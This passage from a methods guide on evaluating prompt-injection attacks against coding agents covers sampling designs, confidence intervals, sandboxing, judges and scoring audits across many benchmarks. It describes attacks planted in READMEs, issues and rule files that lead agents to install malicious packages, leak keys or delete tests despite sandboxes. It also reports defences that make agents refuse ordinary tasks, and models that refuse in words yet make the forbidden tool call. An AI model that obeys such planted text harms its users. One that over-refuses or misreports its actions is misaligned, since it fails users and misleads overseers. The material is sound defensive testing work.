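The subset can't separate the effect of language from the interaction between category and vector, even though each category, vector and language appears twice and every pairing of values from two factors appears once. Statisticians call this aliasing. Suppose that language has no effect, and that attacks succeed 40% of the time except for malicious packages in a README, which succeed 80% of the time. The two Mandarin rows average 60% and the two English rows 40%, so the tester would report a 20-point effect of language that doesn't exist.

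Larger suites can reduce the number of runs by testing each seed case on only some of the combinations. In the 7,200-run example, each seed could get 30 of the 120 combinations of category, vector and perturbation, which is enough to include every pairing of values from any two factors and cuts the total to 1,800 runs. If the builder rotates the 30 from seed to seed, each of the 120 combinations still appears on five of the 20 seeds. However, two particular combinations may have run on different seeds, so a gap between their results could come from the seeds.

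### The fractional grid in RepoGuardBench

*RepoGuardBench* has 94 repair tasks, of which 80 are synthetic and 14 are multi-file tasks selected by hand. It plants attacks in five carriers (README files, issue bodies, code comments, test logs and rule files) and has five inert attack goals. The main experiment covers eight lightweight defences and four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight coding models. Crossing everything would take

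$$94 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 \times 8 = 75{,}200$$

runs. The actual grid has 2,340, or about 3% of that.

To keep comparisons fair, the study uses matched aggregation, which normally means averaging only over combinations that were run for every model or defence being compared. Otherwise, a model that happened to get more rule-file attacks than the others would look weaker than it is.

The grid is large enough to show the effect of model size. The rate at which agents proposed the unsafe action rose from 0% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 22% at 3 billion, 58% at 7 billion and 83% at 14 billion. A difference that large would be visible even with a good deal of noise.

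*RepoGuardBench* is less informative about the defences. An even split of its runs would give each pairing of model and defence about 73, with a margin of error of around 11 points at a 50% success rate even if all the runs were independent. The paper found no statistically clear winner among its five primary defences at preserving the agent's usefulness, but with so few runs, this doesn't show that they are equally good at it.

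Interactions between factors are even harder to measure. Four models, eight defences, five carriers and five goals make 800 combinations, so an even split would leave about three runs for each. One of the study's more useful findings is an interaction. In the strictest sandbox, 2.1% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because a rule file led the agent to delete tests. The sandbox checked which path an action touched, which evidently wasn't enough to identify the deletion as harmful. A test suite with only a few runs per combination could easily have missed such a case.

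### Why seed cases count for more than variants

A builder can raise the number of runs by writing more seed cases or by making more variants of each seed. Variants take much less work, but they usually add less information. If an agent installs a malicious package because the issue makes the package look necessary, it will probably also install it when the issue is translated into Mandarin.

Clustering means that outcomes from the same group, here the variants of one seed, resemble each other more than outcomes from different groups. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures it as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. At $\rho = 0$, variants of a seed are no more alike than any other cases, and at $\rho = 1$, all variants of a seed have the same outcome. With $m$ variants per seed, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

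$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 200 runs with $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is about 36 with ten variants of each of 20 seeds, and about 133 with two variants of each of 100 seeds.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Templates explained about three quarters of the variation ($\rho = 0.74$), so going from five variants per template to ten would cut the standard deviation by only about 2%.

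Projects can also form clusters. On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs that SWEADV takes its issues from, Qiu found a much weaker correlation of about 0.04 within projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Five tasks from each of eight projects were slightly better than 40 chosen at random, because they were spread more evenly across projects.

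These figures describe how well models solve problems, and attacks may cluster more or less strongly. The correlation also varied between submitted agents on the same tasks. A security suite therefore needs its own estimate of the correlation, from earlier results or a pilot. Qiu recommends that a pilot include at least 15 sources with several problems each. The pilot and the main test must not share seeds. Qiu's first analysis accidentally broke this rule because templates that looked separate came from the same original questions. This made one of the analysis's corrections appear to work better than it did.

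The design effect also helps in deciding how to divide a fixed number of runs. The table shows three ways to divide 7,200 runs, assuming $\rho = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration. The margin is for a 95% confidence interval around a success rate of 50%.

| Seed cases | Combinations per seed | Repeats | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 3 | 195 | ±7.0 points |
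| 60 | 120 | 1 | 558 | ±4.1 points |
| 240 | 30 | 1 | 1,846 | ±2.3 points |

The true gap is probably wider, because repeats of one variant resemble each other even more than different variants do. But 240 seeds take far more work to write and check than 20, and paired comparisons of perturbations also require variants.

### What repeats are good for

Repeats reduce the noise from an agent behaving differently on the same input. They can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having picked these cases and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For $n$ independent cases with $K$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

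$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is a case's true success rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same case. Miller works through an example in which true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\text{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $E[\sigma^2] = 1/6$. Three runs per case then cut the variance by 44%. Three times as many cases, at the same cost in runs, would cut it by 67%, which is the most that repeats could achieve even if there were infinitely many of them.

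How much repeated runs help depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, enough repeats can remove almost all the uncertainty. An operator who wants to know how an agent will handle next month's issues needs the wider measure, which has a larger uncertainty interval because it also accounts for the choice of questions.

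*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks through agents' skills, ran one configuration three times on the same 60 cases. The runs produced 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The paper reasonably concludes that the overall rate is stable from run to run. But a different random set of 60 cases would typically shift the rate by about 6.4 points (one standard error), and repeating the same cases can't measure that variation.

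The paper also reports that the number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of its 30 categories. But the 60 cases average only two per category, so a change of one success can move a category's rate by 50 points.

Single cells of a large design have the same weakness. In the 7,200-run example, each combination of category, vector and perturbation has 20 seeds with three runs each. By Miller's formula, the smallest detectable difference between two models in one such cell is about 30 percentage points, assuming the spread of success rates above and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. A tester can compare configurations on averages over many cells, but has reason to be wary of a narrow claim, such as that one agent is safer against Mandarin payloads in PDFs.

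### What 4,176 runs are worth

Attacks succeeded in 66.5% of the 4,176 runs in *IssueTrojanBench*. The usual margin for a 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the result depends heavily on what counts as an independent outcome.

| Assumption | Independent outcomes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is independent | 4,176 | ±1.4 points |
| Seed, category and model fix the outcome | 72 | ±11 points |
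| Seed and category fix the outcome | 24 | ±19 points |

This calculation rests on the stated assumptions, because measuring the clustering would require the raw results. The published rates point towards 72 cells (52/72 for five of the vectors and 12/72 for alt-text). The 24-cell assumption is too pessimistic if taken literally, because success rates differed a great deal between models.

The 11-point margin may also be too wide for some purposes. It treats the 72 cells as random draws from one pool, although Singh and colleagues chose the four categories and three models deliberately. If those stay fixed and only the seeds vary, the seed counts reconstructed earlier give a margin of about 5 points around the 72.2% for those five vectors. But that calculation assumes no uncertainty wherever an attack succeeded on all six seeds, even though such a result is compatible with a true success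 rate as low as 61%.

None of these margins allows for the unrepresentative choice of seeds, which no formula can correct.

### Wilson intervals and zero successes

The usual margin fails most obviously when an attack never succeeds. With $p = 0$, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved the agent immune. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable for small samples in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

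$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, and pulls harder when there are few runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in two runs out of 40. The usual interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%.

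With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

| Runs without a success | Upper end of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 40 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

*DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against indirect injection, reports the 8.8% figure for its cells of 40 runs. The study has 26,222 runs in total, but that doesn't make a zero in a 40-run cell more convincing.

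A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit of $3/n$, or 7.5% for 40 runs. This is lower than the Wilson limit because it is a one-sided 95% limit, while the Wilson interval allows for error at both ends. Either is fine if the tester says which was used.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from an attack that never succeeds. Suppose an attack fails in all 200 runs, which cover ten variants of each of 20 seeds. If the runs are independent, the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate is 1.9%. If all variants of a seed behave alike, the tester has only 20 independent outcomes, and the upper end rises to 16.1%. The tester can't tell from these runs which figure is closer to the truth, because $\rho$ can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. The estimate has to come from attacks that sometimes succeed.

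### Intervals for clustered runs

When there are many seeds, testers can calculate the uncertainty from the results themselves. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The tester subtracts the overall average $\bar s$ from every outcome $s_{i,c}$, adds up the differences within each seed $c$, squares those sums and combines them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\right)^2}$$

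If four seeds have ten variants each and the attack succeeds on 10, 10, 4 and 0 of them, the average success rate is 60%, or six successes per seed. The seeds differ from that average by 4, 4, −2 and −6 successes, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{72}/40$, or about 21 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the ordinary standard error. On real benchmarks with Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by amounts ranging from 10% on one reading test to a factor of three on another.

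Testers can instead estimate the confidence interval by resampling. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, repeatedly draws whole cases at random from its results and recalculates the success rate each time. Drawing whole cases keeps related queries together, so the interval reflects their similarity. Libraries such as *evalci* (2026) can handle clustered and paired results, so testers needn't write the code.

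Both methods need plenty of seeds, and many attack suites don't have enough. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small data sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model.

Qiu tested the problem on real results. With 100 mathematics problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. With 40 coding tasks from two projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, resampling never worked, because there was no other project to compare it with. Widening the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{\text{deff}}$, with $\rho$ taken from a separate pilot, raised coverage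 to at least 93% in all these cases. This is probably the best option for a suite with six or ten seeds.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can post one issue can often post 25. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 25$, this is about 72%. But an attack success rate of 5% is an average over cases, and the formula only works if every case has roughly that probability. The three suites below all average 5%.

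| How the 5% arises | Cases with a success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every case succeeds 5% of the time | 72% |
| One case in ten succeeds half the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One case in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% |

In the last suite, repeating the attack achieves nothing. Putting the average $p$ into the formula can overstate the effect of repeated attempts but never understate it, because each increase in $p$ adds less than the one before. The correct method is to apply the formula to each case and average the results.

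Averages can hide this kind of difference in ordinary benchmarks too. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. On the task that used small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the task about logical fallacies, they were less consistent when they answered the same question again.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attacker goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to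 80% with 25.

If every attack had succeeded 57% of the time, 25 attempts would have made success practically certain. The much smaller rise implies that some attacks worked often and others rarely or never. CAISI did find large differences between the five goals, with a high success rate for running a malicious script and a low one for the large data theft. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, so 25 failures don't show that an attack never works.

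Changing the attack made a bigger difference than repeating it. CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate matters for the same reason as keeping a pilot's seeds separate, because an attack tuned to particular tasks would succeed more often on those tasks than on others.

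CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. With an average of roughly 19,000 attempts per model, an attack that works once in 5,000 tries would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because the formula doesn't account for participants learning from their failures. The number of successful attacks on a model is therefore more informative than whether any succeeded, and CAISI found that this number differed sharply between models.

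It also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and alerts the user 10% of the time, never both, and the attacker has to stop after one alert. An attacker who plans three attempts has about a 13% chance of succeeding, and planning more attempts can't raise that chance above $5/(5+10)$, or one in three.

Three repeats are too few to distinguish a case that rarely succeeds from one that never can. A case with a 5% success rate has an 86% chance of failing all three times. A better plan is to run most of the grid once and a random sample of cases at least 25 times. The tester can then calculate the share of sampled cases that succeeded at least once, and the confidence interval for that share should be based on the number of separate seeds in the sample.

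## Running the agents and scoring penetration

Each run needs a machine on which an attack can succeed without hurting anyone, and a rule for judging the outcome. Both affect the attack success rate. An attack may fail because the model refused, because a sandbox blocked it, or because the test machine lacked a file the attack needed, and recording only success or failure doesn't show which of these happened.

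### A disposable machine

Each run should start on a fresh machine, because an agent that changed a settings file in one run may behave differently in the next. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the group that built CIPR) gave every run a new container with its own copy of the project. They ran the suite's 23 coding tasks on six harnesses, including Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and recorded the exact version of each harness.

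Tests of attacks on an agent's memory or settings need to keep the machine's state between sessions, since the harm may appear only in a later session. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 496 tasks for general-purpose agents that keeps this state throughout each test and wipes it before the next.

The machine must also contain the attack's target. If a payload is meant to extract bank records and there is no bank account, the attack fails every time and the agent looks secure. AgentCanary therefore creates the emails, files, web pages and accounts for each task before the agent starts, and uses local programs to simulate mail, web and banking services. The suite replaces damaging actions with the harmless stand-ins chosen for each attack category.

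Fake secrets should differ from run to run so that when the stand-in server receives one, the tester knows which run leaked it. Zhu and colleagues count a data theft only if the server's record contains that run's secret.

According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that network isolation failed during cybersecurity evaluations. As a simple precaution, testers can first run a harmless script that tries to reach an outside address from inside the machine, and start the suite only if the connection fails.

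The logs should include every prompt the harness sent to the model, every tool call and result, every approval request and its answer, and every action the sandbox refused. Operating system logs can add the processes started, files changed and network connections opened. AgentCanary links these system events to the tool call that caused them, so a tester can trace a changed file back to the agent's decision. The logs and success checks should be kept outside the container, where the agent can't read or alter them.

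### Real products and simulations

A simulated agent environment takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, but it contains only what its builder thought to include. *GitInject* measures how much this limitation matters for agents that run automatically on GitHub. For each run, it creates a repository, starts the real workflow, examines the result and deletes the repository. *GitInject* tested 69 possible attack routes this way, and 14 succeeded. It then tried equivalent tasks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu (which uses a language model to imitate tools).

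| Simulator | Real successes predicted | Real failures wrongly predicted as successes | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The last column is misleading because 55 of the 69 routes failed in the live runs, so predicting failure every time would also give 79.7% agreement. The two simulators with the higher agreement detected none of the routes that succeeded.

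AgentDojo missed some attacks in which the model did what the attacker asked, because the simulated command line returned nothing where the real machine held a working credential. It also let through some attacks that a real sandbox or network rule would have stopped. *GitInject* acknowledges that none of the three simulators was designed for this setting. With only 14 successes, the gap between simulated and real results can't be measured precisely. A simulator that modelled credentials and network rules would be more accurate.

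Testing real products also has drawbacks. The 2,500 runs of *HarnessSecurity-Bench* took 589 hours of agent time, or about 14 minutes each. At that speed, the 7,200-run design from the previous section would take about 1,700 hours per configuration, not 600. Vendors also change their products, so a result may soon describe a version nobody uses. Products that run inside a graphical editor are hard to automate faithfully, which is why Zhu and colleagues left out closed-source products such as Cursor.

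A study can also use a real harness without testing the product as people use it. All six harnesses in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* ran the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which makes the harnesses easier to compare. But the scores don't apply to Claude Code with an Anthropic model or Codex with an OpenAI one.

It makes sense to use simulations to try out payloads and learn how models react to them, and to run the real product to support any claim about penetration.

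### Following the payload through a run

A single success label covers several kinds of behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid harm without noticing the attack, notice the attack and still cause harm, or stay safe only by refusing the whole task. A suite can separate these cases by recording five things about each run.

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Payload read | The payload appears in a prompt sent to the model |
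| Payload accepted | The agent's stated plan or next steps pursue the attacker's request |
| Action attempted | A tool call that would carry out the harmful action |
| Action completed | A changed file, a new process or a fake secret in the server's log |
| User warned | A message to the user that identifies the planted request |

Acceptance is the hardest to establish, because often the only evidence is what the model wrote about its plans. A model can refuse in words and make the forbidden tool call anyway. If the written plan and the tool calls disagree, the tool calls should determine the score. Many suites could merge acceptance with the attempt and lose little.

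The log also needs to record when the agent warns the user. A warning before the attempt lets the user step in, if the agent waits for an answer. If the agent warns the user only after installing a malicious package, the warning is too late, and a suite may fairly count that run as a failure.

An agent can also stop partway through a payload that needs several steps. If it collects the fake keys and never sends them, it has done no harm yet, but it has gone further than an agent that ignored the request. The log should record the last step reached, even if the headline score counts only completed attacks.

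### One hundred runs

Suppose a tester runs an attack 100 times with every guardrail on.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the payload | 20 |
| The model refused | 15 |
| The sandbox stopped the action | 10 |
| The action failed by accident | 5 |
| The action was completed | 50 |

The model complied in 65 runs. Of these, 50 succeeded, the sandbox stopped 10, and 5 failed by accident, perhaps because of a mistyped address or a crashed tool. These counts give several different percentages.

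| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over all runs | 50/100 = 50% | How often does this attack do harm during these tasks? |
| ASR among exposed runs | 50/80 = 62.5% | How often does it do harm once the agent has read it? |
| Compliance among exposed runs | 65/80 = 81.3% | How often does the model go along with it? |
| Sandbox block rate | 10/65 = 15.4% | How often does the sandbox stop a model that has complied? |

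An operator deciding whether to use this agent needs the penetration rate of 50%. A company that trains the model should worry more about the 81.3%, because another customer may run the same model with a weaker sandbox. Neither would learn much from being told that "half the attacks were blocked", because only 25 runs involved a refusal or a block.

The counts also give a rough estimate of how much the sandbox lowered the ASR. Of the 55 attempts it did not stop, 50 (91%) succeeded. If the ten blocked attempts had succeeded at the same rate, the ASR without the sandbox would have been about 59%.

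An agent may warn the user whether it refuses the attack or completes it. Suppose it gave a warning in 12 of the 15 refused runs and in eight of the 50 completed ones. The alert rate is 20%, but the harm still happened in two fifths of the runs with a warning.

### Which guardrail stopped the attack

For each guardrail, the log should record whether the attacker's action reached it, its decision and what happened next. The log needs to continue past a block because the agent may then try another way. If the sandbox refused one command but the attack later succeeded, the run counts as a penetration.

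A guardrail can be scored only on the attacks that reach it. In the example, at most 65 attempts reached the sandbox, because the model had refused 15 others. If the model had refused every attack, the sandbox's block rate would be zero out of zero. Similarly, the harness blocked no attacks in *IssueTrojanBench*, but this doesn't show whether its approval steps would have blocked any, because they were switched off.

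The more direct method is to run the same cases with one guardrail on and then off, changing nothing else. Zhu and colleagues did this for several built-in guardrails, running each task ten times under each setting. The table gives averages over the harnesses in which they could test both settings.

| Guardrail | Attack checks met, off → on | Task checks met, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
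| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file access | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Each guardrail was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the guardrails. The attacks used to test read-only mode, for example, rarely worked even without it, so it had little to stop.

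The averages also hide large differences between harnesses. Limiting file access reduced the attack rate from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. In the approval step, a language model replaced the human and applied the same criteria in every harness, yet attacks encountered 49 of 60 checks in Codex and none of 60 in Qwen Code. The harnesses may differ in which actions they submit for approval. Codex, for instance, normally requests approval only for actions that would go beyond its sandbox.

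These percentages are shares of checks, not of runs. One task in the approval experiment has five attack checks and the other has one, so the first supplies five sixths of the score. A rate of 50% could mean that half the runs were penetrated completely or that every run was penetrated halfway. An operator who wants to know how often something goes wrong needs a count of runs with at least one harmful result.

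### A failed task is not a defence

An agent that fails to start cannot carry out an attack. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, one setting marks a project as untrusted, which is meant to limit what the project's own instructions and configuration can do. With this setting, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so its attack rate fell from 73.3% to zero and its task score fell from 100% to zero.

Including those runs changes the average for this guardrail. Across all five harnesses, it cut the attack rate from 75.3% to 40.3% and the task score from 100% to 80%, which suggests a guardrail that sometimes refuses to work. Without Gemini CLI, it cut the attack rate by only about a third, from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the task score stayed at 100%.

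In a subtler case, the agent has to repair a project's list of packages. With network isolation on, the success rate of attacks on Claude Code fell from 100% to zero, and the task score fell from 96% to 76%. In a typical run, the network policy blocked the package registry that the task required, so the malicious step, which would have run during installation, never ran. This prevented the theft, but the run doesn't show whether the policy would have stopped it if the installation had gone ahead.

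Testers should therefore give accidents their own label and investigate them. Timeouts, missing tools and model errors all lower the ASR, and a later version of the product may fix them without changing its resistance to attack. If the accident rate is high, testers should repair the test and run it again. They can drop unclear runs from the total, as Zhu and colleagues do with checks that return no verdict, if they report how many they dropped and from which configurations.

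### Checking the machine or asking a model

A program can examine the machine after a run and determine whether a file changed or a secret reached the server. This check gives the same answer every time, and persuasive text can't influence it. A language model can instead act as judge, reading the record of the run and interpreting what happened.

Checks of the final state miss anything that left no trace by the end of the run, such as a file the agent created and then deleted. They also miss anything the programmer didn't anticipate. For example, a search for the exact fake key won't find a shortened version of it. The final state can't show whether the agent refused a payload or overlooked it. Logs of processes and connections made during the run fill some of these gaps.

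Wang and colleagues' February 2026 survey criticises such checks as too coarse. Four of the five benchmarks it reviews rely mainly on rigid yes-or-no criteria. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench check the state of the environment, InjecAgent checks which function the agent called, and OpenPI checks whether the output contains a given string. Only BIPIA uses a language model as judge. The survey concludes that rigid checks miss attacks that succeed in substance, so reported success rates are too low. That is plausible for string matching, but the survey doesn't measure how many attacks the checks missed.

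Judges make other mistakes. They may score a run as a refusal even though the agent went on to make a tool call, or accept an agent's report that it finished when the files show otherwise. They can also follow the planted instruction themselves, which is why AgentDojo uses fixed checks. A judge's verdicts can change when its vendor updates the model.

Some outcomes still need a language model to judge them. *GitInject* includes attacks in which the planted text persuades an agent to approve a code change that contains a security flaw. No file or credential shows that a review was bad, so a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked every such verdict they reported. *GitInject* uses a program to score every outcome that can be read from the repository itself.

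Li and colleagues go further and use language models to judge everything, including whether harm occurred, because they consider long and varied runs too hard to capture in fixed rules. The judges receive the system's record of processes and file changes, but there is little reason to use a model to determine whether a file still exists when a fixed check can do it. Using fixed checks for completed actions and a model judge for refusals and warnings would avoid most of the weaknesses of both methods.

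The choice of what to check matters as much as the method of checking. One defence tested in *GitInject* stopped the agent from merging code changes but still let it comment on them. All nine attacks still counted as successful, because the checks tested for the attacks' original goals, such as a misleading review. A check for merged code would have given the defence a much better score.

### Validating a judge against people

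To validate a judge, at least two people label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. The sample should include many examples of the rarer outcome, which usually means oversampling runs that the judge flagged and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. It should also cover every configuration, since a judge may make more errors with one agent's style than with another's.

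Overall agreement is a poor summary, as it was for the simulators. In CIPR, GPT-4o disagreed with the human labellers on only six of 192 records, but the counts imply that it missed three of their 20 warnings. Two rates describe a judge better. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds, and specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. With both, a tester can correct the rate the judge reports:

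$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge reports that attacks succeeded in 5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is $0.02/0.87$, or about 2.3%. More than half of the reported successes would be mistakes, even though the judge is correct in about 97% of runs. This is a strong reason to have people read every reported success when there are few of them. Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so the corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the reported one.

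The human labels need checking too. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement in a related task, in which people and language models rated the security features of 40 harnesses from documentation and source code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two human raters reached 0.91 and three language models reached 0.67. These figures may overstate how much more the people agreed, because the calculation ignored ratings of "unknown" and kept a feature only if at least two raters in the group gave another rating. One "unknown" could therefore remove a feature from the people's figure, but it took two to remove one from the models' figure. The people's figure covers 192 features and the models' figure covers 323.

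Their method also required the models to cite specific lines of evidence for each rating, and a program checked that the cited lines existed. Testers could likewise require an attack judge that claims the user received a warning to quote the message. To check for warnings, the judge needs only the agent's messages to the user, so the tester can leave the payload out of the judge's prompt and remove one way of fooling it.

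### Usefulness and false alarms

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on attacks. A suite therefore has to measure ordinary work as well. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, use three figures:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks solved with no attack present
- utility under attack: the share of user tasks solved with planted text present
- attack success rate

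In an extreme example from their results, a detector of planted text cut the ASR against a GPT-4o agent from 56.1% to zero, but also cut benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%. The agent was tested on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which they had added attacks. The detector would have looked like a perfect defence if they had measured only ASR.

Wang and colleagues noticed that a speedup can be a sign that a defence makes an agent refuse too much. One defence they tested, Progent, blocked some kinds of attack almost completely and made the agent about a fifth faster than it was with no defence. The agent was faster because it refused early, and its success on ordinary tasks fell below 30%.

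Many suites for coding agents would miss this. Zhu and colleagues compare ten earlier suites and find that five, including *IssueTrojanBench*, don't measure usefulness. None of the ten compared results with a harness's own guardrails on and off.

Combining the scores into one number is risky because it can reward an agent for doing nothing. For attacks hidden in outside content, AgentCanary's total score gives a weight of 0.6 to the absence of harm, 0.2 to noticing the attack and 0.2 to finishing the user's task. An agent that does nothing would get 0.6. In tasks that test the agent's own judgement with no attacker involved, the absence of harm has a weight of 1, so the same agent would get full marks. The three separate scores are more informative, and they support one of the paper's main findings, that agents with safe outcomes often hadn't recognised the attack.

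One useful combined metric is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails. An agent that does nothing scores poorly, as does one that follows the attacker's instructions.

Benign controls also give the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which the agent warned the user or a guardrail blocked something. Even a low rate can matter because real attacks are rare. If one issue in 1,000 contains an attack and an agent wrongly warns about 2% of the others, the user sees about 20 false warnings for each true one and may soon stop reading them.

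A defence's warnings and the agent's usefulness need to be measured separately. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a defence, the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove any planted instructions. They report no false positives, but benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They examined nine tasks that had become less reliable and found two in which the Sanitizer had removed information the agent needed. They attributed the other seven to the agent's own mistakes.

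The benign control tasks should resemble the work the agent will do. One defence in *GitInject* runs the agent only on changes from trusted contributors. It stopped all nine attacks and blocked only one of five benign tasks. It would block far more legitimate work in a project that receives most of its changes from strangers, because the agent would not run on those changes.

### Audits of the scoring

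Errors in the scoring code can outweigh any difference between agents. While testing the Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited the benchmarks they used and found defects in both AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

In several AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced information the user's task depended on. In one, the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack overwrote the bill's items and amounts. No agent could complete that task, even if it resisted the attack, so the benchmark recorded missing data as a loss of usefulness.

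Some of AgentDojo's checks on the user's task were also too strict. In one case, the agent had to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. An agent that sent the correct summary and a second message failed. The audit moved the planted text so that it no longer replaced essential information, and rewrote the checks to test the content of the result.

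The main defect in Agent Security Bench inflated the attack success rate (ASR). The agent chooses a set of tools for each part of a task, and the benchmark added the attacker's tool to that set even if the agent hadn't chosen it. Any use of that tool then counted as a success. The audit instead let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's.

| Benchmark and measure, GPT-4o with no defence | Original | Repaired |
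|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, ASR | 73.6% | 9.3% |

The first change is an increase of 11.3 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of more than 18%. The second is an eightfold drop, so most of the measured vulnerability came from the benchmark's design. This is the opposite of the error that the February 2026 survey expected from rigid checks. A yes-or-no check can overstate or understate vulnerability, depending on what it counts.

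The repaired 9.3% may still be too high, because some of the attacker's tools do nothing harmful. The benchmark also measures usefulness poorly. Its tools return fixed answers whatever the agent asks, and the score depends only on which tools the agent used, so a model that called every available tool except the attacker's got full marks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using the original Agent Security Bench figures in future work. They say the same of InjecAgent, which doesn't measure usefulness at all.

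Scoring problems are also common outside security. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an automated auditor, BenchJack, on ten popular benchmarks of general agent ability and found 219 distinct flaws.

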